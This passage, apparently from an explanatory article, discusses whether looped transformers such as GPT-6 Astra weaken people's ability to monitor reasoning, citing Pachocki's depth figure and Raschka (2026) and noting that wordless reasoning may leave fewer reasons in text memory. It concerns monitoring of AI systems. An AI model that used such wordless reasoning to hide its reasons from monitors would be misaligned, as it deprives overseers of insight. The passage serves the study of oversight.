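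Pachocki's figure is reassuring about the worst case, in which a model does nearly all its reasoning without words. But depth is only an indirect measure of how well people can monitor a model. Tests of how often monitors catch misbehaviour in Astra's reasoning would be better evidence, and the position paper asked developers to publish such results. Looping is also different from a company's decision not to display a chain of thought. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats whether the two are related as an open question.

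The dispute is about computation within a step, not stored memory. Looping does not give a model memory that lasts between sessions, so a looped model still needs external memory to recall last week's instructions. A developer could require that memory to be text whatever the model's depth. However, a model that reasons more without words may also record fewer of its reasons in its notes, so an inspector would learn less from them.
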